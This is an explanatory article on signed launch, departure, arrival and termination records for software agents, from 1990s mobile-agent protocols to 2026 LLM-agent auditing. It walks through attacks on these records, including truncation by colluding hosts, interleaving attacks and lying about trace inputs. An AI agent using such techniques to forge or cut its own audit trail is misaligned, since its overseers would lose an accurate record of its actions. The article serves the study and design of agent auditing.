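# Signed records of where a software agent has been: launch, departure, arrival and termination logs

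## What a signed movement record is and what it is meant to show

A signed movement record is a short digital statement that a particular software agent started on, left, reached or stopped on a particular machine, with a signature that outsiders can check. A software agent is a program that pursues a task with some autonomy and acts on systems beyond the one that started it. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and answers for it. A host is a machine or platform on which the agent runs. An agent's records, in order, give its path, which is the list of hosts from launch to termination.

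Computer scientists first designed such records in the 1990s, for programs that carried their own code and data between servers. Interest has returned with agents built on large language models. In November 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, held a session on auditing agents at its San Francisco meeting.

### Why anyone would want an agent's path

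The usual reason for keeping signed movement records is to establish who is at fault when something goes wrong. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Without linked records, the user cannot tell which of the three agents went wrong or whom to ask for a refund. An agent cannot pay because it has no legal standing, so Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose tying agents to people or companies, much as licence plates tie cars to drivers.

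An older example shows why location can matter as much as identity. In *Security for Mobile Agents*, Farmer, Guttman and Swarup imagined a travel agency's program that visits the servers of two competing airlines in turn. The first airline's server secretly changes the number of seats in the program's memory from two to 100. The program then books up the second airline's cheap fares, so real customers have to fly with the first. Jansen and Karygiannis (1999) warned in *Mobile Agent Security*, guidance for the US standards institute NIST, that unless someone notices at once, the culprit may be impossible to find after the program has moved through a few more servers.

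A recorded path also helps after a break-in, when the owner of a compromised machine has to work out which agents ran there and who owned them. Each host logs only its own part of the path, and two hosts may log the same event differently, so somebody has to combine the logs.

A host may also want to know where a stranger's program has been before deciding whether to run it. Jansen and Karygiannis expected some hosts to turn away agents that had visited unapproved platforms. Similarly, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) notes that the information people need to decide whether and how to deal with an AI system may not exist or may not be available to them.

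These records also reduce privacy. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, observes that linked records could expose a person's purposes as well as their actions. In her example, an agent looks for a flight that suits a traveller's medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their current employer finding out.

### Four things that "moving" can mean

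In the plainest sense, a software agent moves by migrating. It stops on one host, travels with its code and its state (the contents of its memory), and carries on at the next. *Is Code Still Moving Around?* (Carzaniga, Picco and Vigna, 2007) calls this strong mobility if the program resumes exactly where it stopped, and weak mobility if it has to restart on arrival, perhaps with some saved data. A departure and arrival log suits migration well because the agent is in one place at a time and every hop has a sender and a receiver who can each sign for it.

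Migration is also rare. Carzaniga and colleagues cite a census of 72 mobile-agent systems in 2000, but by 2007 they could find no widespread application. One reason was that an agent collecting data grows with every hop, so moving it between hosts could use more network capacity than sending the same queries from its home machine.

Copying an agent, unlike moving it, leaves the original where it is, so the path becomes a tree. A log of departures and arrivals only partly fits this, because the new host can sign for an arrival but nothing departed. The log would need another type of event, "copied", with a pointer to the parent. Even then, an auditor may not be able to tell which copy did what. Farmer and colleagues argued that nobody can reliably tell an agent from its clone, since the two have identical code and signed data and the agent has no private key to sign anything new with. Otsuka,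 Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reach a similar view of today's systems. Anyone with a model's weights can run many instances at once, and nobody can enforce uniqueness without some tie to hardware.

In a hand-off, an agent passes a task to another agent instead of moving itself. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes router agents that pass a customer's query to a specialist agent, and coding agents that start workers for sub-tasks. A movement log can record the launch of such a worker, but it should not record a hand-off as a "departure" and an "arrival", because the agent that receives the task is a different program and may have a different operator. For a hand-off, an auditor needs to know what authority passed between the agents. Kühlewind and Birkholz use a separate type of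 record for this, which contains the delegator, the recipient, the permitted scope and any limits.

Most AI agents of 2026 stay in one place and call remote services, such as a bank, a mail server or a code repository. Reid and colleagues describe the standard design as a language model inside a loop of ordinary software, called the harness. The model plans a step, the harness carries it out through some tool, the model reads the result, and the loop repeats. A departure and arrival log for such an agent would be accurate but nearly useless, because it would show a launch at A, a termination at A, and nothing about what happened in between. A receipt, meaning a signed statement by a service of what it received from the agent, fits better. Even the term "host" is ambiguous here, because the harness may run on a laptop while the model runs in its developer's data centre.

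The log's usefulness depends partly on how much agents will travel. In *Why AI Agents Need Passport Stamps*, the developer Warren Koch expects them to move between platforms as people move between countries. Reid and colleagues, who consulted firms in mid-2026, found mostly in-house productivity agents and tightly restricted customer-facing ones, neither of which travels much.

### Hashes, signatures and chains

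A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. The common function SHA-256 turns any input, from one letter to a whole disk, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody has a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so if the hashes of two files match, the files are the same.

However, computing a hash requires no secret, so a person who alters a file can also compute a new hash for it. The comparison is therefore only as reliable as the stored hash. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes a research assistant with a hash-chained notebook, points out that a mismatch is decisive, but a match proves only that nothing has changed since the recording.

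A digital signature adds the secret, a private key that only the signer holds. It is mathematically linked to a public key that anyone can have. To sign, the signer hashes the message and combines the hash with the private key. IEEE's *Digital signatures* describes a procedure in which the checker uses the public key to recover the expected hash from the signature and compares it with a fresh hash of the message. If the two hashes match, the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. Some signature schemes test an equation instead, with the same effect.

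A hash chain links records by storing in each one the hash of the record before it. Editing an earlier record changes its hash, so the hash no longer matches the copy in the next record.

### The minimal record and a worked example

Jansen and Karygiannis wanted every security log to hold at least a name, a time, the type of event and whether it succeeded. A movement record needs somewhat more. Its minimal fields are:

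- agent identifier
- event type: launch, departure, arrival or termination
- host
- counterpart host, meaning the one at the other end of the hop
- time
- hash of the agent's code and state
- hash of the previous record
- signature over all the fields above

The identifier has to pick out one running instance, which is difficult because thousands of instances can share the same model and configuration.

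The host, not the agent, signs the record. The basic reason, given by Farmer and colleagues, is that an agent cannot safely carry a private key onto a machine its operator does not trust, since that machine can read everything the agent carries. An agent on its operator's own machine can keep a key, but then the operator is in effect vouching for itself. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that an agent's own log is useful telemetry, but deny that a third party can treat it, by itself, as binding on anyone.

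If an agent starts at host A, moves to B and then to C, and ends at C, there are six records. In the table, c is the hash of the code, which should never change, and s0 to s3 are hashes of the state, which changes as the agent works.

| Record | Event | Host that signs | Counterpart | Time | Code and state | Previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | launch | A | none | 09:00 | c, s0 | none |
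| 2 | departure | A | B | 09:20 | c, s1 | hash of record 1 |
| 3 | arrival | B | A | 09:21 | c, s1 | hash of record 2 |
| 4 | departure | B | C | 10:05 | c, s2 | hash of record 3 |
| 5 | arrival | C | B | 10:06 | c, s2 | hash of record 4 |
| 6 | termination | C | none | 11:30 | c, s3 | hash of record 5 |

A checker starts with the public keys of A, B and C. For each record, the checker verifies the signature, then hashes the whole previous record, including its signature, and compares the result with the hash stored in the current record. The checker then tests whether the records are consistent. Each departure should pair with an arrival at the named counterpart. The state hash should be the same on both sides of a hop (s1 in records 2 and 3, s2 in records 4 and 5), which means that the state did not change in transit. The code hash should be c throughout.

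If someone changes the time in record 3, the arrival at B, from 09:21 to 09:51, B's signature no longer matches the altered fields, and the hash of record 3 no longer matches the one stored in record 4. An outsider can't fix either mismatch without B's private key.

B itself can sign the altered record again, put the new hash into record 4 and re-sign that too, since both records are its own. But record 4 will then no longer match the hash in record 5, which C signed. Until C has signed, B can rewrite its part of the history as often as it likes and nobody can tell from the chain.

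The state hashes would also help with the dishonest airline. If B is the first airline's server, B has signed for state s1 on arrival and state s2 on departure. An auditor with copies of both states can check them against the hashes and see that two seats became 100 while the agent was at B. With the hashes alone, the auditor learns only that the state changed, as one would expect of any agent that did some work.

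Record formats roughly like this are now in circulation. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one that chains records with SHA-256 hashes, partly to meet the logging requirements of the European Union's AI Act. It specifies exactly how to write each record as text, because one extra space would change the hash. Signatures are optional, which is a weakness when they aren't used. Anyone holding an unsigned chain can alter a record and recompute the hashes from that point on.

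### Five questions to ask of any record

An auditor reading such a log wants to know who signed it, whether it has been altered, when and in what order the events happened, whether anything is missing, and whether its contents are true. A valid signature settles the first two questions. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023) lists the same two uses for signatures, authenticating the signatory and detecting unauthorised changes. A recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, so the signer cannot easily disown the record later. All of this assumes that the key belongs to B and has not been stolen.

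A signature alone does not establish time or order, because the time in a record comes from the signer or the signer's clock. The chain helps with order. Record 4 contains the hash of record 3, so record 3 must have existed first. The chain also limits how far B can misdate its two records, provided A and C are honest. B must have made them after A's departure record of 09:20, whose hash they build on, and before C's arrival record of 10:06, which builds on theirs, so it can misdate them only within that 46-minute window. Nobody signs after C, so C could write the termination record a week late and date it 11:30, unless an independent time-stamping service is involved.

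Completeness is even harder to prove. If someone deletes records 5 and 6, the other four still verify, which is called truncation. The reader sees a departure to C with no arrival, and may wonder whether the agent was lost on the way, C declined to sign, or someone deleted the later records. If record 4 is deleted too, the agent appears to be still at B. Public append-only logs can expose deletions, but only of records that reached them. If B secretly sends a copy of the agent to a fourth host, D, and neither host records it, the chain has no gap. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies the underlying difficulty with such chains, which is that every hop has to add its signed part and nobody can always enforce that across mixed systems.

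A valid signature does not prove that a record is true. C can sign a flawless termination record and leave the agent running, because nothing in the mathematics of the signature depends on what C's processor is doing. A 2026 IETF draft for signed, hash-chained agent records describes a related limit. Its evidence covers what someone recorded and the integrity of that record, but not whether the recorded action was correct or legal. Farmer and colleagues went further and listed as impossible any general assurance that a remote host has not been tampered with, that it runs an agent correctly, or that it runs the agent to the end.

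### Who might cheat

The agent may use another agent's identifier to shift blame, or deny a transaction it took part in. Kühlewind and Birkholz assume that the agent is untrustworthy, since its behaviour is what is being examined.

A host has more power, because the agent is only data to it. It can alter the agent's state, copy it, kill it without notice, send it to the wrong place, or sign for an arrival that never happened. The operator has the clearest motive, because it answers for the damage, and it often runs the launching host as well. Whoever keeps the log cannot forge the hosts' signatures, but can withhold records, cut off the end of a chain, or give different auditors different versions. Outsiders can interfere too. Jansen and Karygiannis describe an eavesdropper who captures an agent carrying a purchase order and replays it, so that it buys several times.

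Several of these parties may also collude. B and C together can rewrite records 3 to 6 at any later date, and only someone who kept the old final hash would notice. They cannot remove B from the path, because A signed a departure to B. If one operator holds the keys of all three hosts, however, it can produce six valid records of a journey that never took place. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose having independent services keep their own records and registering important records in more than one public log. They concede that their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if parties in all the roles collude.

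## Signed itineraries of the mobile agents of the 1990s

The researchers who designed the first signed path records, for agents that literally moved between machines, already worried about collusion between hosts. According to Roth's *Obstacles to the Adoption of Mobile Agents* (2004), Jim White of the Californian company General Magic probably coined the term "mobile agent" around 1994. Programs written in General Magic's language, Telescript, could stop on one machine and continue on another. An agent's data objects could travel with it or stay behind. Farmer and colleagues noted the pitfall that a second agent's reference to an object stopped working if the object left.

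IBM Japan built the Aglets system on Java. An aglet carried its code and the values of its variables when it moved, but not its place in the program, so this was weak mobility.

Supporters thought that travelling agents would reduce network traffic and avoid delays. *Mobile Objects and Mobile Agents*, which Lange wrote at General Magic, also stressed that an agent could keep working independently of the process that created it. This mattered for devices that were often offline. In an example from *Mobile Agent Protection with Data Encapsulation and Execution Tracing* (Suen, 2003), a traveller called Alice wants a flight from Los Angeles to Chicago. She sends an agent from a pocket organiser to a series of airlines, and it returns with their prices.

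### Path histories

Some early systems relied on trusted machines. An Aglets host refused any agent that came from a machine outside its list of trusted peers, and Jumping Beans sent each agent back to a secure central server between visits. Jansen and Karygiannis thought such rules too restrictive for agents that choose their route as they go. The Aglets rule also covers only the machine that sends the agent, and that trusted peer may have accepted the agent from a machine that is not on the receiving host's list.

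David Chess and colleagues (1995) and Joann Ordille (1996) proposed a fuller record, the path history. Each host writes an entry with its own identity and that of the next host, signs it together with the previous entry, and sends the whole list on with the agent. After reading the list, the receiving host can refuse the agent or limit its resources. The host can check every signature, which takes longer with each hop, or save time by reading only the names.

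Jansen and Karygiannis valued path histories mainly as a deterrent, since a signed entry does not stop a host from tampering with the agent while the agent is there. The agent also carries its path history with it, so every host on the route can rewrite the history as far as the signatures allow, and a host with a bad reputation has a reason to try.

### Yee's codes and forward integrity

In 1997 Bennet Yee of the University of California, San Diego, proposed partial result authentication codes to protect the results an agent collects. The agent starts out with a list of secret keys, or with a function that generates them. At each host it uses one key to compute a code over the result obtained there, then destroys that key before moving on. The owner keeps a copy of all the keys and uses them to check the codes when the agent returns.

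The agent no longer carries the keys for its earlier results, so a later host cannot compute a valid code for an altered result. Yee called this property forward integrity. The results an agent collected before meeting a dishonest host remain safe from undetected changes. Forward-secure signing keys apply the same idea to signatures.

The scheme is seriously vulnerable because a host can copy the current key before the agent destroys it. If the agent carries a generating function, the host can also compute the later keys. When the agent returns to this host or reaches an accomplice, either one can replace earlier results and produce valid codes for them. Zhou, Onieva and Lopez, in *Protecting Free Roaming Agents against Result-Truncation Attack*, call this the main weakness of Yee's design.

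Yee also considered having an independent service time-stamp the results at each stop. Jansen and Karygiannis report that he worried an agent would then have to wait at every host for the service's next time period, which would limit how fast it could travel.

### The chained signatures of Karjoth, Asokan and Gülcü

Hosts can keep private keys even though agents cannot. Karjoth, Asokan and Gülcü (1998), in *Protecting the computation results of free-roaming agents*, therefore gave the job of signing to the hosts. They designed a family of protocols, whose formulas Al-Jaljouli (2004), in *A Proposed Security Protocol for Data Gathering Mobile Agents*, sets out side by side. In the basic version, a home host P₀ sends the agent to hosts P₁, P₂ and so on, and each host Pᵢ adds one entry, Oᵢ:

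Oᵢ = Signᵢ( Encrypt₀(mᵢ, rᵢ), hᵢ )

hᵢ = Hash( Oᵢ₋₁, Pᵢ₊₁ )

Here mᵢ is the result from host Pᵢ, such as a price. The host encrypts it with the home host's public key, so only the home host can read it. The random number rᵢ stops a rival from encrypting every plausible price with the same public key and looking for a match. The hash hᵢ covers the whole previous entry and the name of the next host. Finally, Pᵢ signs the whole entry.

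The home host starts the chain with a dummy result m₀. It has no previous entry to hash, so it uses its secret random number:

O₀ = Sign₀( Encrypt₀(m₀, r₀), h₀ )

h₀ = Hash( r₀, P₁ )

Suppose that the agent which travelled from A to B and C now carries on to D and E and then returns to A. A is the owner's machine, and the other four hosts are airlines. With the first four prices from Suen's example, the chain looks like this:

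| Entry | Signer | Encrypted for A | What the hash covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| O₀ | A | dummy result, r₀ | r₀ and the name B |
| O₁ | B | $245, r₁ | O₀ and the name C |
| O₂ | C | $259, r₂ | O₁ and the name D |
| O₃ | D | $226, r₃ | O₂ and the name E |
| O₄ | E | $300, r₄ | O₃ and the name A |

When the agent returns, A verifies the five signatures and recomputes the five hashes, taking the name of each next host from the signature on the following entry. A changed price breaks the chain just as a changed time did in the six-record log. If somebody has deleted C's entry, two checks fail. The hash in O₁ contains the name C, but the next signature is D's, and the hash in O₃ covers the deleted entry.

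The airlines can make the same checks along the way, except that they cannot read the prices or recompute the first hash, which depends on A's secret number. So the chain also records the agent's path, though without times.

A chain that anyone can read also tells each airline which competitors the agent has already visited. Karjoth and colleagues therefore offered a second version, in which the host signs its result first and then encrypts the signature:

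Oᵢ = Encrypt₀( Signᵢ(mᵢ), rᵢ ), hᵢ

hᵢ = Hash( Oᵢ₋₁, rᵢ, Pᵢ₊₁ )

The extra random number in the hash prevents outsiders from testing guesses about the next host. But this privacy makes the chain useless as a path history, because a host can no longer see where the agent has been or, as Al-Jaljouli points out, even who sent it. Two other versions replace the hosts' signatures, one with keyed codes and the other with temporary signing keys that each host makes for the next.

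### How entries disappear

Karjoth and colleagues said their protocols provided both forward integrity and resistance to truncation. Jansen and Karygiannis agreed that the chain was stronger than Yee's codes, because a host that the agent visited twice, or that had an accomplice, could not change its own entry without breaking the chain. But this holds only while the later entries stay in place.

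E receives the agent with entries O₀ to O₃. It cannot delete the last two and add its own entry after B's without B's help, because the hash in B's entry covers the name C. B has a motive to help, since its $245 is the best price if D's $226 is removed.

1. E tells B that it has the agent and sends it the chain.
2. B signs a new entry in place of O₁, with the same O₀ in the hash but with E as the next host.
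3. E discards the old O₁, O₂ and O₃ and puts B's new entry after O₀.
4. E signs its own entry, whose hash covers B's new entry and the name A, and sends the agent home.

A now sees a trip from A to B to E and back, with every signature and hash correct. C and D have done nothing wrong, and nobody has stolen their keys. B may also raise its price to $299, just below E's. E and B could send the shortened agent to hosts of their choice before it returns home, so that genuine entries from other airlines fill the gap. Al-Jaljouli calls this growing a fake stem.

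In general, two hosts must co-operate to remove everything between them. A single host is enough if the agent visits it twice. If the agent had gone from D back to B instead of on to E, B could have removed C and D by itself. A dishonest host may arrange such a return by sending the agent backwards.

The attack does not even violate forward integrity as Yee defines it, because B is the first dishonest host on the route and C and D add their entries after B.

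A would notice the missing airlines at once if it had fixed the route in advance. But a free-roaming agent chooses its own route, so A has no list to compare with. C and D may still have the visit in their own logs, although A has no reason to ask them.

*One-Way Signature Chaining* (Saxena and Soh, 2005) later proposed signatures from which nobody can remove an intermediate link without removing them all. This would not help against B if B had saved a copy of the agent during the first visit, because the saved chain is already short and B has no links to remove. Al-Jaljouli's remedy includes having the agent request that every host erase its memory of the visit before sending the agent on. Al-Jaljouli concedes that a host may ignore the request. The owner would then need detailed traces of what the host ran to find out.

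### Roth's attacks

In 2001 Volker Roth of the Fraunhofer institute for computer graphics in Germany published another kind of attack. He presented it at a workshop in Montreal in May as *Programming Satan's Agents*, and presented a revised version that December in *On the Robustness of Some Cryptographic Protocols for Mobile Agent Protection* (Roth, 2001). Roth (2002), the journal version of the Montreal paper, covers flaws in protocols by Corradi, Karjoth, Karnik and their colleagues, including some that relied on secure coprocessors (tamper-resistant chips inside the host).

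These are interleaving attacks, in which the attacker combines pieces of one run of a protocol with pieces of another. Al-Jaljouli explains a simple case. An owner encrypts a message with B's public key, signs the package and gives it to an agent to carry. An attacker intercepts the agent, removes the owner's signature and copies the encrypted message into their own agent, which they sign and send to B. B decrypts the message, as it would for anybody, and the attacker's agent carries the plain text back to the attacker.

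The same trick works on the chained signatures, and it removes the need for an accomplice. Suppose E wants to remove D's low price, and B, C and D are all honest. E writes its own program, gives it copies of O₀ and O₁, and sends it to C. The last entry names C as the next host, so the chain looks correct to C. C would notice the problem only if it also checked which machine had sent the program. C answers the program's question and signs a new entry for an onward trip to E. E then replaces O₂ and O₃ in A's agent with this entry, which removes D from the recorded path. If E dislikes C's answer, it can send the program again with a different question.

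The protocol assumed that an honest host's signature shows that the owner's agent was there and asked the owner's question, but nothing in the formulas ties an entry to a particular program or trip. Jansen and Karygiannis had warned in 1999 that a host should include the time and the query in what it signs, because otherwise an agent could get it to sign arbitrary data.

A second paper by Roth (2002) offers replacement protocols meant to withstand interleaving. The design of Zhou and colleagues also deals with part of the problem, because the owner signs a hash of the agent's code together with a number unique to each trip. C would therefore recognise that E's program was not A's. However, E could still send C a second copy of A's own agent unless C remembered which trips it had already served.

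### Two agents that record each other's route

Truncation and interleaving are both possible because the record travels inside the agent, where the hosts it describes can tamper with it. Before publishing his attacks, Roth had worked on keeping the record outside the agent. In his *Secure recording of itineraries through cooperating agents* (1998), the owner sends out two agents, which travel through separate groups of hosts.

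*An improved itinerary recording protocol for securing distributed architectures* (Allée, Pierre and colleagues, 2005) describes a protocol in which one agent, b, records the route of another, a. At every stop, a sends b the names of its previous and next hosts over an authenticated channel, which also identifies a's current host to b. Agent b then checks that the current host is the one a had named as its next, and that the previous host is the one from which a last contacted b. If both match, b adds the next host to its record of the route.

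In the airline example, B and E could still alter agent a however they liked, even erasing every trace of C and D. But a would have reported to b from both C and D, and b's memory is on a host outside B and E's group. The owner compares the two agents' accounts when both have returned.

The protocol assumes that no host on agent a's route colludes with any host on agent b's route, but it allows any collusion among hosts on the same route. Roth defended this as a middle position, arguing that it is no more realistic to assume all hosts are hostile and colluding than to trust them all.

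This method requires a second travelling program and a secure connection at every stop. Jansen and Karygiannis also note that if one agent disappears between two hosts, its partner cannot tell which host destroyed it. For some tasks the partner can stay on the owner's machine, which removes the danger from hosts on a second route but requires the owner to remain online.

Jansen and Karygiannis also describe a more resource-intensive scheme, in which several copies of the agent do the same work and the hosts at each stage forward only the copies that arrive with valid credentials and signed routes. The scheme tolerates some collusion as long as most hosts are honest. But it is suitable only for tasks that can safely run several times, so it can't be used for a task such as buying a plane ticket.

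Allée and colleagues wanted to do without Roth's assumption. In their version, agent b moves whenever agent a does. The owner picks b's route in advance, at random, from hosts that don't sell what a is shopping for, and a carries a signed copy of the route so that it can find b. For each entry in a's itinerary, a's current host signs the names of the previous and next hosts, and b's current host then signs those names together with the first signature.

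Suppose a host on agent a's route sends a to the wrong place and asks a host further along agent b's route to alter the record to hide this. The second host cannot forge the two signatures on the old entry. Even if b's earlier host also colludes and signs again, the next entry still has the signature of the host that a actually reached, and the owner sees the mismatch. If the accomplice is the host where b runs at the next step, it can make b overlook the problem at first, but b finds it one step later or the owner finds it at the end. In several of these cases the owner learns that somebody cheated but not who.

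Some attacks still succeed. If a host on b's route can launch its own agents and collect suitable signed entries from a's hosts, it can substitute one of those entries, because they are not linked to a particular agent. This is another interleaving attack, four years after Roth's paper. Allée and colleagues also describe how five hosts, spread over both routes, could conspire to send fake agents round and correct the whole record. Their protocol therefore still assumes that large groups do not collude across the two routes, though it drops Roth's stricter assumption that no pair does.

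The protocol was tested on five Windows 2000 computers in a local network, with an agent that visited two suppliers. Agents with itinerary recording spent around seven seconds on a supplier's machine, roughly 700% more than the shopping agent alone, mostly because they had to set up a secure connection. The whole trip took about 70% longer. Roth's original protocol was about as slow, so dropping his assumption added very little time. In the tests, the protocol caught a host that diverted the agent. Collusion between the two routes was tested only to a limited extent, so the evidence for those attacks is the written analysis of each case.

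### Asking earlier hosts to sign

The remaining repairs leave the record in the agent but make it harder for two hosts to rewrite. In 2002 Cheng and Wei proposed that a host must get its predecessor's signature on its new entry before sending the agent on. To cut the chain after C, an attacker would then need both C, to sign a new entry, and B, to countersign it despite having already signed one.

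Zhou and colleagues found that a loop defeats this defence. If the agent goes from B to C and straight back to B, B is both the predecessor that countersigned C's entry and the next host to receive the agent. Each host in this scheme uses a temporary key certified by its predecessor, so B can invent a new temporary key for C and sign C's part itself. In their repair, C also puts its real temporary key inside the encrypted part of its entry, under its own permanent signature, so after a forgery the owner finds two different keys for C. Each host must also check that the two hosts before it are different. This reveals each host's identity to the next two hosts, which slightly reduces privacy. By their informal analysis, the scheme withstands any two colluding hosts but not three.

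In 2008, Warnier, Oey and colleagues developed a similar idea for AgentScape, an agent platform from the VU University Amsterdam, in *Enforcing Integrity of Agent Migration Paths by Distribution of Trust*. They first considered a central registry, to which the sending and receiving hosts both report every hop. Such a registry can reveal that agents keep vanishing at the same host. But it is a single point of failure, and a group of dishonest hosts can pass an agent among themselves without reporting anything, as long as it returns to the host where the registry last recorded it.

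Their alternative spreads the registry's job over the hosts on the route. Suppose the agent has made hop 1 from A to B and is about to make hop 2 to C. B requests A's signature on a permit for hop 2. Warnier and colleagues call this permit a waiver. A checks that the new hop number follows that of its own hop, signs the waiver, and makes a note. B attaches the waiver to the agent and sends it to C. C checks the chain and contacts A to confirm that the agent has arrived. If C's details differ from A's note, C refuses the agent. Otherwise, C starts it.

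A issues only one waiver for this hop from B to C, and C uses it up by confirming. When B and E later try to remove C and D from the path, they need a waiver for a hop from B to E. A refuses because it has already signed one from B to C. If an agent never returns, the owner can also follow the waivers to the last host that had it.

Two neighbouring hosts can still cheat if the route contains a loop. Suppose the agent travels from A to B, C and D, then back to C and on to E, and that B and C are both dishonest. B signs a second waiver for C's departure, with the old hop number but with E as the destination instead of D. E asks B to confirm it, B does so, and the detour through D disappears from the recorded path. The protocol therefore assumes that at least one of the two hosts before the receiver is honest. To guard against n dishonest hosts, Warnier and colleagues propose that at least n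 + 1 preceding hosts take part in issuing each waiver. All of them would then have to be reachable whenever the agent left a host, and they would have to keep records of agents that had left them long before.

Forbidding loops would close the gap in theory, but a host can use several internet addresses to pass for several hosts, so the rule is only as reliable as the system for establishing who owns which key. Another option is to alternate between trusted and untrusted hosts. In the extreme case, the agent returns to its home host after every visit. Warnier and colleagues trace this arrangement to Ordille's "two-hop boomerang agents". The owner then has its own record of every stop without relying on assurances from the other hosts, but the agent loses much of the benefit of roaming.

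Warnier and colleagues were still implementing and testing their protocol when they published it, and they gave no measurements.

### Why mobile agents fell out of use

In 1999 many researchers still expected agents to spread. Kotz and Gray (1999), in *Mobile Agents and the Future of the Internet*, thought that trends at the time might lead to an internet based largely on mobile code, and in many cases on mobile agents. A year later, they discussed the field's future with a group that included Karjoth. *Future Directions for Mobile-Agent Research* (Kotz, Gray and Rus, 2002) reports that they concluded the field should turn to mobile code of every kind instead of concentrating on agents. In 2004, Roth wrote that the only mobile agents in widespread use were malware.

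The best-documented reason mobile agents did not spread widely is performance. Vigna (2004), in *Mobile Agents*, cites a 1997 comparison he co-wrote, in which agents generally did worse than simpler methods such as calling a procedure on a remote server or sending it a piece of code to run once. The simpler methods also spread widely, as JavaScript in web pages and as database queries. There is also evidence of security problems. In 2001, Vigna and two colleagues found three Java-based agent systems open to a number of attacks. Agents could also visit only machines whose owners had installed the right software, and few had.

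It is much less certain how far each of these problems put off potential users. Karjoth and Posegga argued in *Mobile agents and telcos nightmares* that mobile agents were not secure enough for large commercial use on a telephone company's network. Vigna adds that agents were hard to design and debug, that they closely resembled worms, and that nobody knew whether a host should check the identity of an agent's developer, its signer, its sender or the last host it had visited. These explanations are plausible, but Vigna says that his list rests largely on his own experience, and Roth calls his account of the failure personal and biased. The common explanation that mobile agents failed because of security fears is therefore still conjecture.

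## Vigna's execution traces: recording what ran as well as where

A signed path shows that the agent visited airline B, but not whether B ran it properly. Farmer and colleagues had suggested that each host check an arriving agent's state against the programmer's rules. Hohl (1999) points out in *A Protocol to Detect Malicious Hosts Attacks by Using Reference States* that such rules would miss a rigged price comparison. The agent keeps only the lowest price and discards the figures needed to check it.

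Giovanni Vigna made the first full attempt to record what an agent ran as well as where it ran. In *Cryptographic Traces for Mobile Agents* (Vigna, 1998), he proposed that every host keep a trace, a log of the program statements it executed and the outside data it supplied. The host signs a hash of the trace when the agent leaves. An owner who suspects cheating can then demand the trace, run the program again and compare the results.

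### The protocol, message by message

Suen sets out the version for agents that visit several hosts. It uses a trusted third party to hold the signed messages, so that the owner can go offline. For an agent that goes from its owner A to B and then to C, the messages are:

1. A sends B the code and the starting state, encrypted so that only B can read them. A also signs a statement with the hashes of both, the names of B and the third party, the time, and a number unique to this trip.
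2. B checks the hashes, countersigns A's statement and sends it to the third party as an acknowledgement.
3. B runs the agent and keeps the trace. When the agent wants to move on, B signs the name of C, the hash of the new state, the hash of the trace and the trip number, and sends these to the third party.
4. B sends C the code and the new state, again encrypted, with B's signed hash of that state and A's original statement.
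5. C countersigns both statements and sends them to the third party, and so on along the route.
6. The last host sends its two hashes to the third party and the final state to A.

The third party therefore holds a movement log with extra hashes in it. Message 2 serves as B's arrival record and message 3 as its departure record. With the chained signatures of Karjoth and colleagues, B and a later accomplice could cut C out of the path, but here they cannot, because B's message naming C is already out of their control. However, Suen points out that only A's original timestamp travels with the agent, so nobody can tell whether later hosts passed the agent on promptly.

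The third party is also a single point of failure. Hohl describes a variant without a third party, in which each host sends its signed hashes to the next host and gets back a signed acknowledgement of the state.

The traces can be fairly short because they don't need to record data for most statements. If a line adds two of the program's own variables, anyone with the code and the starting state can work out the result. Vigna called statements like this white. A black statement brings in something from outside the program, such as a price or the time of day, so the trace has to include the value.

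### One altered value

Suppose A's agent asks three airlines, B, C and E, for a fare, and runs these five lines at each:

```
1  read(price)
2  if price < best:
3      best = price
4      shop = list[i]
5  i = i + 1
```

The agent starts with 999 as the best price so far. If everyone is honest, the three visits look like this (the table leaves out the variable "price" from the states, since each visit overwrites it):

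| Host | best, shop, i on arrival | Trace | best, shop, i on departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 999, none, 1 | 1 (price = 245), 2, 3, 4, 5 | 245, B, 2 |
| C | 245, B, 2 | 1 (price = 259), 2, 5 | 245, B, 3 |
| E | 245, B, 3 | 1 (price = 300), 2, 5 | 245, B, 4 |

Now suppose C changes "best" from 245 back to 999 before running the program. Because C's price of 259 is lower than 999, the program records C as the cheapest shop. E runs the program honestly, and the agent returns with C at $259 as the best offer.

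A happens to see B advertising $245 and becomes suspicious. A collects the signed hashes from the third party and the traces from the airlines, and checks that each trace matches its hash. A then reruns the program from the start, taking the prices from the traces. The rerun of B's visit ends with 245, B, 2, which matches the hash B signed and C acknowledged. The rerun of C's visit starts from that state, reads 259 and ends with 245, B, 3. But C signed the hash of 259, C, 3, so C cheated. E did nothing wrong, since its result follows from the state C sent.

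C cannot replace the trace with a better one later because the third party has the hash of the original. C could also have left the data alone and forced the test in line 2 to come out true, a trick that Hohl describes. This would not have changed the code or its hash, but the rerun would have caught it in the same way.

### What the traces miss

C can cheat more effectively by lying about the input. If it records a price of $240, the rerun ends with C as the cheapest shop and every hash matches. The lie may not help C much here, because A now has signed evidence of an offer at $240. Lying matters more when the input is a fact about someone else. If the agent, while at C, asks B for its current fare over the network, C can change or suppress the answer, and the rerun will use whatever C recorded. B could prevent C from changing the answer by signing it, but C could still suppress it.

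Hohl lists other attacks that leave no sign in the agent's final state. A host can read the agent's secrets, or make the agent buy something and then send on another copy that it has not tampered with. The trace shows one correct run, but the host may have run the agent other times as well.

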